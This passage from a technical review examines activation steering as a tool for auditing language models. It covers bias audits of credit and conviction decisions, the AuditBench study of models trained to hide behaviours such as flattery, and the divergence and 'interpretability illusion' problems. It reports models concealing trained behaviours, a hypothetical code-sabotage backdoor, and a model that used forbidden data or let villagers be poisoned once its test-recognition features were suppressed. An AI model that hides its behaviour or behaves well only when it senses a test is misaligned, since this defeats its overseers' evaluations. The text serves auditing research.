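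For comparison, Cyberey and colleagues ran tests that changed only the prompt. On admissions and medicine, most models showed differences of less than one percentage point between groups. Steering also gave low sensitivities on these tasks, so the method does not find bias in every case.

The results for credit were different. These are the scores for gender, where a negative number means that women received fewer bad ratings than men:

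| Model | Stated gender | Most strongly gendered names | Steering, stereotype sentences | Steering, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

(Elsewhere the paper swaps the scores of −1.30 and −1.78 for Qwen2.5.) For Llama 3.1, stating the applicant's gender made a difference of less than one point, while steering gave a sensitivity of about five.

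On convictions the contrast was larger. A positive number here means more convictions for Black defendants:

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering, dialect sentences | Steering, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

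For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, changing the defendant's dialect made a difference of less than three points, while steering gave a sensitivity of nearly 20. The sensitivity fell to 4.62 with a vector from the second dataset, in which people wrote as themselves and as members of another race. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often, the opposite of the result from steering.

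### Checks on the audit

To check whether the models' ratings really depended on gender, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the loan applications, using US records of how many girls and boys received each name. Names given more often to girls lay further towards the feminine end of the steering vector, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. More feminine names also led to fewer bad ratings in all four models, as steering in the feminine direction had.

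For Llama 3.1, the most strongly gendered names produced a difference of 4.26 points, close to the result from steering. This is good evidence that the test with stated gender had missed something. It is also a partial test of realisability, since a name is an ordinary input that changes the model's representation of gender. But the effect depended heavily on the choice of names, and including every name given to girls at most 10% or at least 90% of the time reduced the difference to 1.26 points. Names can also suggest age and ethnicity. Cyberey and colleagues measured each name's position on the vector with the prompt "The gender of [name] is", so they did not establish how far the name moves the activations when the model reads a loan application.

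A further check asked whether steering disturbed the model's use of other information. The first-order Sobol' index of a variable xᵢ, such as credit history, is the share of the variation in the output y that the variable accounts for by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

On the credit task, steering changed the indices of the five most important variables by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stated gender and 0.07 for names. On the admissions task, steering lowered the index for grades by up to 0.05 in Ministral, while stating gender and race raised it by 0.06.

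This suggests that steering doesn't have side effects on how the model weighs the other variables, but it can't detect a vector that raises or lowers everyone's rating by the same amount. If steering adds five points to each applicant's risk, both variances stay the same, and so does every index. A "gender" vector that also contained a general signal of creditworthiness could therefore pass. Cyberey and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which would at least show how much an arbitrary edit of the same size changes the ratings.

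### What the disagreement can mean

Part of the gap between the two kinds of test comes from their units. A prompt-based score compares two groups, while a slope gives the change for one unit of λ, which is half the range the audit covers. If the response is a straight line, Llama 3.1's rate of bad ratings changes by about ten points from one end of the range to the other. The calibration doesn't show whether loan applications ever push the model that far, because it uses sentences full of gender stereotypes.

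The gender cues in the prompts may also have been too weak. One word in a long profile may hardly affect the model's representation of gender, whereas a real application contains many small cues. The results with names support this explanation for Llama 3.1 on credit.

The prompt-based tests also disagreed with each other on convictions. A model might have learned to respond cautiously when someone mentions race but still judge people by how they speak. This would explain the negative scores for stated race, but not why three of the four models convicted speakers of African American Language slightly less often. The steering vector came from sentences in the same two dialects, so one would expect the dialect itself to have a similar effect. Cyberey and colleagues found that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one it was labeled with, which may explain part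 of the discrepancy. The vector may also contain other differences between the two sets of sentences, such as formality.

The names test covered only credit, so no comparable test on ordinary inputs supports the judicial results. Saul-7B's score of 19.66 is a reason to investigate the model further, but it is not an estimate of how many more Black defendants the model would convict, especially since another vector for the same concept gave less than a quarter of that sensitivity.

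### Steering as a source of leads

An auditor can also use steering to form hypotheses about a model and then test them with ordinary prompts. An unrealistic edit does less harm here, because a false lead wastes time but need not affect the audit's conclusion.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. In each run, an automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator had 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

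The steering tool showed the investigator a normal reply and a steered reply to each message. One steering vector came from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. The other came from the difference between replies that began like a confession and replies that began neutrally. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strengths on a subset of the models, balancing how much the steered replies revealed against how coherent they remained.

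With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the honesty vector reduced this to 22.3%. Steering often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these leads instead of continuing with more productive questions. The confession vector was more useful and outperformed ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool, which gave the model many varied fragments of text to complete and did not use activations.

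The benefit of internal access also depended on how the model had learned its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues averaged the results for five tools that use activations, including both steering vectors, and compared them with conversation alone. With the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only from 33.5% to 34.4% on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for the document-trained models and 3.8 for the others. A tool that helps with an easy target may therefore not help with a model that conceals its behaviour better.

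### Steering against signs of a test

Developers have used the same technique to study whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. If it does, good results in safety tests may not carry over to real use. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers identified features, or directions in activation space, that seemed to represent this recognition. They then inhibited these features while testing the model on scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. One feature, labelled "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on such scenarios over the course of training.

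The model showed concerning behaviour more often in settings where it mentioned less often that it might be in a test. In one scenario, the unedited model refused to train a content filter on user data marked "do not use". With the feature inhibited, the model used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another scenario, the unedited model called the situation a test and declined to continue, while the edited model kept a mine at full production as contaminated water poisoned nearby villagers. No edit raised the rate of concerning behaviour above that of the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

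The researchers also checked whether the activity of the features predicted the model's behaviour without any edit. This matters because an edit can have a large effect through a feature that contributes little to natural variation in behaviour. They drew ten responses to each of 100 tempting prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the natural variation.

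These results don't show how the model would behave in real use. The scenario still contains every sign of a test, and the edit only stops the model from registering some of them, whereas a real situation would contain fewer signs. Inhibiting a feature for suspicious content might also weaken caution that the model needs in real use, such as when it receives a fraudulent email. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles, and it calls for more realistic tests.

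The practice has continued in 2026. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting such representations. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

Auditors also have to choose how strong to make such edits. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose responses contained a marker for 98.1% of benchmark questions but only 4.4% of prompts from a collection of real conversations. The researchers tried eleven sets of layers at three strengths, from 4% to 12% of the typical length of an activation. They kept the setting that changed the marker rate most without changing accuracy by more than five points. The accuracy limit excludes edits that damage the model, but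 an edit could still change the marker rate for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the results for a learned direction in one model, Olmo3-32B Think, closely followed those for a random direction.

Rewriting the prompt avoids the question of realisability, because the new prompt is itself an input. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) compared steering with prompt rewriting on six small open models, using 200 prompts that the models confidently classified as tests. Steering alone changed the classification to real use in 27.0% of cases on average, rewriting the prompt to remove signs of a test changed it in 48.2%, and combining the two changed it in about 70.5%. Steering worked better on the larger models, changing the classification in 41.0% of cases for Phi-3 Medium and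 17.5% for the smallest version of Gemma 3. However, these figures measure how the models classify prompts, and a model that classifies a prompt differently may not behave differently.

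## Activations that ordinary inputs do not produce

When an auditor rewrites a prompt, the model still computes all its activations from a real input. But an edited activation may lie outside the model's natural distribution, meaning the activations it produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation edited out of this distribution a divergent representation.

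The paper points out that conclusions drawn from edits usually assume that the edited state is realistic for the model, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. Some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. The paper also cites research on counterfactual explanations, including work by Stutz and colleagues on adversarial examples on and off the data manifold, so the connection to recourse is no longer only an inference.

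### Mixing two natural states

Even an edit that uses only natural values can leave the natural distribution. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and combine the first number of one with the second number of the other, as a researcher does when patching a single neuron. The result is c + (u₁, v₂), and its distance from the centre is

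√(u₁² + v₂²).

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both originals lie on the edge of the disc, but the mixture is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

Grant and colleagues also prove which regions avoid this problem. If every mixture of two natural activations is natural, replacing one number at a time can produce any combination of natural values, so the region must contain all these combinations. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the only convex regions that contain all these combinations are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The bank's past customers are far from filling a box. Someone with one customer's income of 60 and another's savings of 11 would be unlike any of them.

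The proof shows that some mixtures leave the region, but not that most do. In the disc example, mixing two activations that are both within r/√2 of the centre always gives a point inside the disc. Measurements are needed to find how often edits diverge in practice.

### Divergence in three common methods

Grant and colleagues measured it for three methods that researchers use on language models.

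Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average activations, as many steering methods do. Researchers used Llama 3 8B to repeat a published experiment on how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity, with 100 contexts and four token positions in each.

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it to find features they can interpret, then put the approximation back into the model. This test used 2,000 activations from one layer of the same model.

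Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation that stores a chosen variable. It learns a new set of coordinates for the activation space while keeping the model's weights fixed. To do this, it swaps the values of a few coordinates between two inputs and adjusts the coordinate system until the model's output changes as it should if the variable had changed. The test here used 1,000 activations from an earlier experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model.

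To compare edited and natural activations, they used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set would have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. With mean-difference patching, plots showed divergence even at the layer where the distance was smallest. The appendix adds other measures, including two that recourse researchers also use: kernel density estimates and the distance to the nearest natural case.

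Grant and colleagues stress that these results do not invalidate the methods or their findings. An edited activation can differ from every natural one in ways that do not affect the conclusion.

### Harmless divergence

Some changes to an activation cannot affect what follows. A layer typically multiplies an activation h by a matrix of weights W. The null-space of W consists of every change v for which Wv = 0, and for such a change

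W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers. Raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 leaves the sum unchanged, even if no text produces the resulting pair. Grant and colleagues extend this idea from one matrix to the rest of the network. A change belongs to the behavioural null-space for a set of states if adding it to any state in the set leaves the output the same.

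Another of their examples involves two numbers that normally rise and fall together, where the output depends on the second number only through its sign. Suppose the natural states include (1, 1) and (5, 5). Copying the second number from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1), a pair that never occurs naturally. But the second number is still positive, so the output doesn't change, and the divergence doesn't undermine a claim about which numbers affect the output.

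The same edit could be harmful for a different claim. In the sum example, it changes how much each number contributes to the total, so it would distort a study of the separate contributions. A researcher might also edit within the null-space on purpose, to confirm that doing so has no effect. For these reasons, Grant and colleagues do not think anyone can list all the harmless divergences without first specifying the claim.

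They do propose a practical test for cases where only the output matters. The researcher uses an edited activation's closest natural neighbours to estimate the natural region near it, takes the part of the activation that lies outside this region, and adds that part to many other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, the researcher classes the divergence as harmless.

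Nadaf (2026) uses a quicker rule in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures how far a patched activation lies from the average, relative to the natural variation in each direction. It classes a distant activation as harmless if the patch has little effect on the score and as pernicious if the effect is large. This works as a warning, but we can't infer the cause of an effect from its size. The rule would flag an unusual patch with a large effect even if it worked through the right mechanism, and it would miss a patch whose effect appears only in other contexts.

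### A hidden pathway

Divergence is harmful when it makes an edit appear to confirm a claim about the model's ordinary operation that is false. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which this happens. It receives an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

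ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states.

A researcher who wants to turn class B into class A subtracts the average of B, (0, 0, 1, 0.5), from the average of A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to each natural state of B gives these results:

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
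|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit flips the decision in both cases, but in case 1 it does so entirely through unit 3, which no natural state activates. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. Someone who checked only the output would not notice it and might conclude that the direction represents class A.

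Case 2 isn't quite normal either, though it looks better because unit 1 is also active in a natural state of class A. Here, unit 1 is positive only because the edit leaves 0.5 in the fourth number, which is 0 in both natural states of class A.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of its natural states. Here the hull is the line segment between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). After this move, the decision no longer flips, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the flip.

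The numbers support the weaker conclusion that the check gives opposite results depending on whether one uses the hull or the natural states themselves. For both edited states, the nearest point in the hull is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A. All three units are 0 there, so the score is 0 and the network does not assign this point to class A. It is the only point on the line with this property. Moving the edited states to the nearest natural state of class A instead would make the score positive again, at 0.25 or 0.5.

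A convex hull differs from the natural distribution because it includes points between natural states that may never occur. Recourse researchers had the same problem with averages, since the average of the bank's approved employees and approved pensioners was the profile that plausibility was supposed to rule out. This flaw in the check does not affect the main result. The table still shows that an edit can have exactly the expected effect through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The network is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens in large models.

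### Dormant changes

An edit may also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. To illustrate this, Grant and colleagues add a final layer with three outputs and a number k that depends on the context:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 · unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + k − 1

The network predicts the class with the highest output, and predicts A if A and B tie. For the edited state in case 1, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B are both 0.25 and C is k − 0.5. The network therefore predicts A when k is at most 0.75, and C above that. None of the four natural states leads to C unless k exceeds 1.25. At k = 1, then, the edit produces class C, which no natural state does. A researcher who tested the edit only with small values of k would miss this and conclude that the edit only turns class B into class A.

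Finding every such effect would require testing every context, which is infeasible. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the null-space and test their edits in varied contexts. This implies that an auditor who has checked a steering vector on loan applications should check it again before using it on medical questions.

### A dispute over optimised directions

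Another problem with DAS is that it searches for whatever direction changes the output in the desired way, so it can find one that the model does not normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes. A counterfactual search with a similar aim can end at one of the model's errors.

If v is a direction of length 1, patching along it replaces only that component of an activation h with the corresponding component of another activation, h′:

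h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

The patch works only if activations differ along v between the two inputs and moving along v can change the output. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of v. The direction may be the sum of a disconnected part, which varies with the input but lies in the null-space of everything that follows, and a dormant part, which could change the output but hardly varies on ordinary inputs. When a researcher patches along v, the variation in the disconnected part then produces movement in the dormant part.

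Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1, which gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and patches in the state for the input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for the input 5 without changing the third unit, which normally determines the output.

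The same thing can happen when two contributions normally cancel. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the output is h₁ − h₂ + h₃/2 + h₄/2, and h₁ always equals h₂, so only h₃ and h₄ normally affect the output. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, so h₂ appears to determine the output. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

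Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. A typical sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave something away, and stops just before naming the recipient, so the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. It was a promising place to look for disconnected directions because its weights compress 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect.

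They trained DAS to find a direction for name position inside this block, and another in the running total to which every block adds its result. Then they patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names:

| Patched part | Fall in preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation inside the feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction inside the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
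| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the running total kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation of name position.

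They called the result for the block an "interpretability illusion". Several of the researchers who had developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the result simply reflects the geometry of activations. Ordinary inputs make activations vary in many directions, and this variation need not avoid the null-space of later weights. A direction that the model really uses will therefore often have a disconnected part as well.

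Wu and colleagues apply the test for illusions to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal, to show that the test can reject a good direction. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this new direction from the input 5 into the input 1 gives an output of only 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

This loss arises only because the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and after rescaling to that length the patch gives the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, with no loss. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would increase the loss, but the calculation shows that it removes the loss. The rescaled test does not support the other side either, because it also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. In a network with a single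 output, all directions that affect the output have the same connected part, apart from its length and sign. The example therefore cannot settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues also concede in a footnote that the distinction between faithful and illusory directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units makes them swap roles.

The results for GPT-2 are better evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found that DAS flipped about 4% of predictions in the block, compared with 70% in the running total. They regard 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, so the result should not have misled anyone. They also distrust the measure based on preference. If the model's probability for the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would show a fall of about 50%, though the prediction would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had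 anticipated this objection. They write that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half is significant even if it can't flip the prediction alone.

Both sides agree that the block has little to do with name position in ordinary text. They still disagree, mostly about which claim the patch was supposed to support. The patch is good evidence that movement along the direction can influence GPT-2's answer, but poor evidence that GPT-2 uses the block for this purpose, especially as patching the whole block had almost no effect. Later work has moved towards this view. Grant and colleagues, including Christopher Potts, who also co-wrote the reply, count movement along a dormant direction as a form of divergence and hold that its harm depends on the claim being made.

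### Penalising divergence

If divergence can mislead, one remedy is to search for edits that cause less of it. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that they call the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each edit, they look for natural activations with the values that the edit is meant to produce. If an edit should change an applicant's gender and keep the income the same, for instance, the target could come from texts about applicants with that income and the other gender. The target h_CL is one such activation or the average of several, and the penalty for an edited activation ĥ is

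½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

The loss term falls as the edited activation gets closer to the target and points in a more similar direction. Like the energy term in ECCCo, it is added to an existing objective with an adjustable weight.

In the experiment with the seven-billion-parameter model, a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without changing the accuracy of DAS. Accuracy here means the share of edits after which the model gives the correct answer for the new value.

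A second experiment used artificial activations. In each one, two numbers determined which of ten classes it belonged to, and the other 16 were noise. A small network learned to classify them. Grant and colleagues then compared ordinary DAS with a version trained only on a modified CL loss, which compares just the parts of the activation that carry the variables. Divergence along the two relevant numbers was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the modified loss. Accuracy was above 99% for both.

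Lower divergence also seemed to help the edits work on new classes. Grant and colleagues trained DAS on four classes that lay close together and tested it on four that were farther apart, and they also did the reverse. The modified loss did better than the ordinary one. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But these runs used different losses, so something other than divergence may account for part of the relationship.

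Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. Their small ReLU network suggests a further risk, because averaging the two natural states of class A gives the target (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not assign to class A. Ordinary DAS training would counteract a pull towards this point because its loss rewards the right output, but the modified loss has no such term. Using a single natural activation as the target avoids the problem.

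### Steering along a curve

Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line, and the farther it moves, the more likely it is to leave the natural distribution. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B at increasing strengths and compared the probabilities of two answers to the same question, one expressing a chosen concept and the other its opposite. Stronger steering increased the model's preference for the answer with the concept, until the effect levelled off. It also lowered the combined probability of the two answers, which they treat as a measure of how well the model can still do the task. They explain this by assuming that strong steering pushes activations off the manifold. They did not measure whether it does, but curves derived from the assumption fit the results closely. Other explanations might produce similar curves.

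Two other papers from 2026 study cases where researchers can see the shape of the manifold. Suppose a model represented the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. An activation halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from the point for any day. A path around the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

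Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved routes between activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations at one layer for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the first curve.

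At each step, they measured how far the output probabilities p were from the nearest point q on the curve of ordinary outputs, using the distance

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ),

which is 0 if p and q are identical. These are the totals along the path:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

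The totals were 2.8 times lower on average along the curve. Steering along the curve moved the probability steadily from one day to the next. When steering followed the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

This result is partly unsurprising, because the curve passes through the average natural activation for every answer, and outputs at those points should be fairly ordinary. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a more informative search in the opposite direction, starting from the curve of ordinary outputs and looking for activations that would produce them. The activations they found lay closer to the activation curve than the straight line did. For weekdays, the fit to the curve (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, where the fit was weakest,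 it was 0.47, compared with 0.24.

Similar patterns appeared with a grid of arbitrary words that the model learned from its prompt, and with a small video model that predicts a car's motion in a valley. In the video model, straight-line steering produced frames in which the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous.

Leaving the curve can also change a property the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched that distribution. They then tried to steer the predicted mean from 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. When they steered along a straight line between the average activations, the predictions halfway, around a mean of 500, were much too spread out. Steering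 along a fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. Following a family of linear probes trained to recognise different means also preserved the spread, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

Auditors can't yet apply these methods to most questions of interest. In both papers, the researchers already knew the order of the values, and the model's next word directly displayed the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy have a geometry that these methods can recover. Staying on the curve also doesn't show that an edit works through the named concept. To show that, an auditor must compare the edit with others that have a similar effect.

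### States that ordinary prompts leave out

All these remedies estimate the natural distribution from a sample of prompts. In algorithmic recourse, FACE can fail to find any path to approval for residents of a district where the bank has never lent. This suggests that a manifold fitted to activations from ordinary prompts may likewise exclude the rare states an auditor is looking for.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to sabotage code when it sees a phrase that occurs in one of every million prompts. If an auditor estimates the natural distribution from 100,000 random prompts, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A steering vector that reproduced the state behind the sabotage would then look divergent, and a method that pulled edits back towards the sample would remove the effect the auditor needed to see. Even if the phrase appeared once in the sample,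 a density estimate would probably treat the resulting activation as an outlier, as it did the one customer with an income of 44 and savings of 18.

The CL loss has the same difficulty in a more obvious form, because its target must be a natural activation with the desired values. If the auditor has no prompt that makes the model behave deceptively, the auditor has no such target. An auditor who follows a curve can reach only the values that the chosen prompts cover.

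An experiment by Sarfati and colleagues shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. They gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched without warning to a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. A curve fitted only to settled lists with a standard deviation of 100 leaves out this uncertain state, although the model reached it from an ordinary prompt without any edit. The straight-line edit also produced predictions that were too spread out, but an auditor could tell whether its activations resemble those after the switch only by including such prompts in the comparison.

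## Showing that an edit works through the named concept

An edit can produce a completely natural activation and still mislead researchers. Suppose a language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". One number in its activation, g, records the subject's gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman), and another, n, decides the verb (−1 for "is", 1 for "are"). Suppose also that the model never uses gender to choose the verb. A researcher who thinks it does could describe the activation by two new numbers, g and n − g, and patch only the first. For the man, these are −1 and 0. Copying in the woman's value gives 1 and 0, which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1. The model now writes "are", and the researcher wrongly concludes that gender controls the verb.

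The model produces the activation (1, 1) for "The women next to the counter", so no measure of distance from natural activations would flag it. The problem is the new coordinates, which change the verb whenever gender changes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call this a parasite feature, which is a link between a direction that separates the inputs and an unrelated direction that steers the output. In their account, parasite features include the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described.

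They found such a feature for this very rule in the model Pythia 1B, using a search slightly more flexible than ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS). A second case could fool a careful researcher, because the hypothesis is reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, and a benchmark had proposed that it computes whether to carry a one. Patching the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 81, and the search found a direction that controlled the tens digit in this way. Yet removing the two dimensions it had found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. (Other components may have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence and not proof.)

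The researchers exposed the problem by moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional edited space and recording the outputs. For the parasite features, inputs separated along one diagonal and outputs along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, each group of unedited inputs already lay in the region that produced that group's output.

### Edits matched by their side effects

A more common check compares a steering vector with random directions of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) aims to make that comparison fairer and determine what it can establish. Its main test used a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with mistaken users. The vector was the average difference between activations on paired answers, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). In every pair, the desired answer began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so the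 vector could represent correcting errors or simply saying no.

Two edits of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Luo and colleagues therefore matched edits by their effect on unrelated prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the unedited model gives the possible next tokens probabilities pᵢ and the edited model gives them qᵢ, the divergence is

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

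The divergence is 0 when the edit changes nothing. An edit that changed the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 71% and 29% would have a divergence of about 0.10. The strength of every direction was adjusted until its average divergence over 16 tokens was between 0.09 and 0.11. The behaviour under study was not used in this adjustment.

For small edits, the change in a behaviour score s is then roughly

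√(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv),

where κ is the divergence, v the direction, ∇s the direction in which the score rises fastest, and F a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction. With κ fixed, directions differ only in how much of their disturbance goes into the behaviour.

Luo and colleagues compared the vector with 320 directions from each of three families:

1. Isotropic directions point anywhere in the activation space with equal probability.
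2. PCA directions are random mixtures of the eight main directions in which the activations vary.
3. Sign-randomised directions come from the same pairs as the real vector. A coin toss decides whether to reverse each pair's difference before averaging.

The third family keeps the texts and the procedure but is meant to remove the consistent association with the behaviour. To pass, the vector had to beat all three families on both its mean effect and the seventh-lowest of its 128 effects, which represented its weakest cases. Luo and colleagues tested reversal and transfer separately and set the pass marks before seeing the results.

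### What the 960 directions did

The vector raised the score by 4.23 on average. The table compares this increase with the effects of the comparison directions. A cosine of 1 means a direction points the same way as the vector, 0 means it is perpendicular, and −1 means it points the opposite way.

| Family | Effect exceeded by 5% of directions | Directions that beat the vector | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
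|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 8% |
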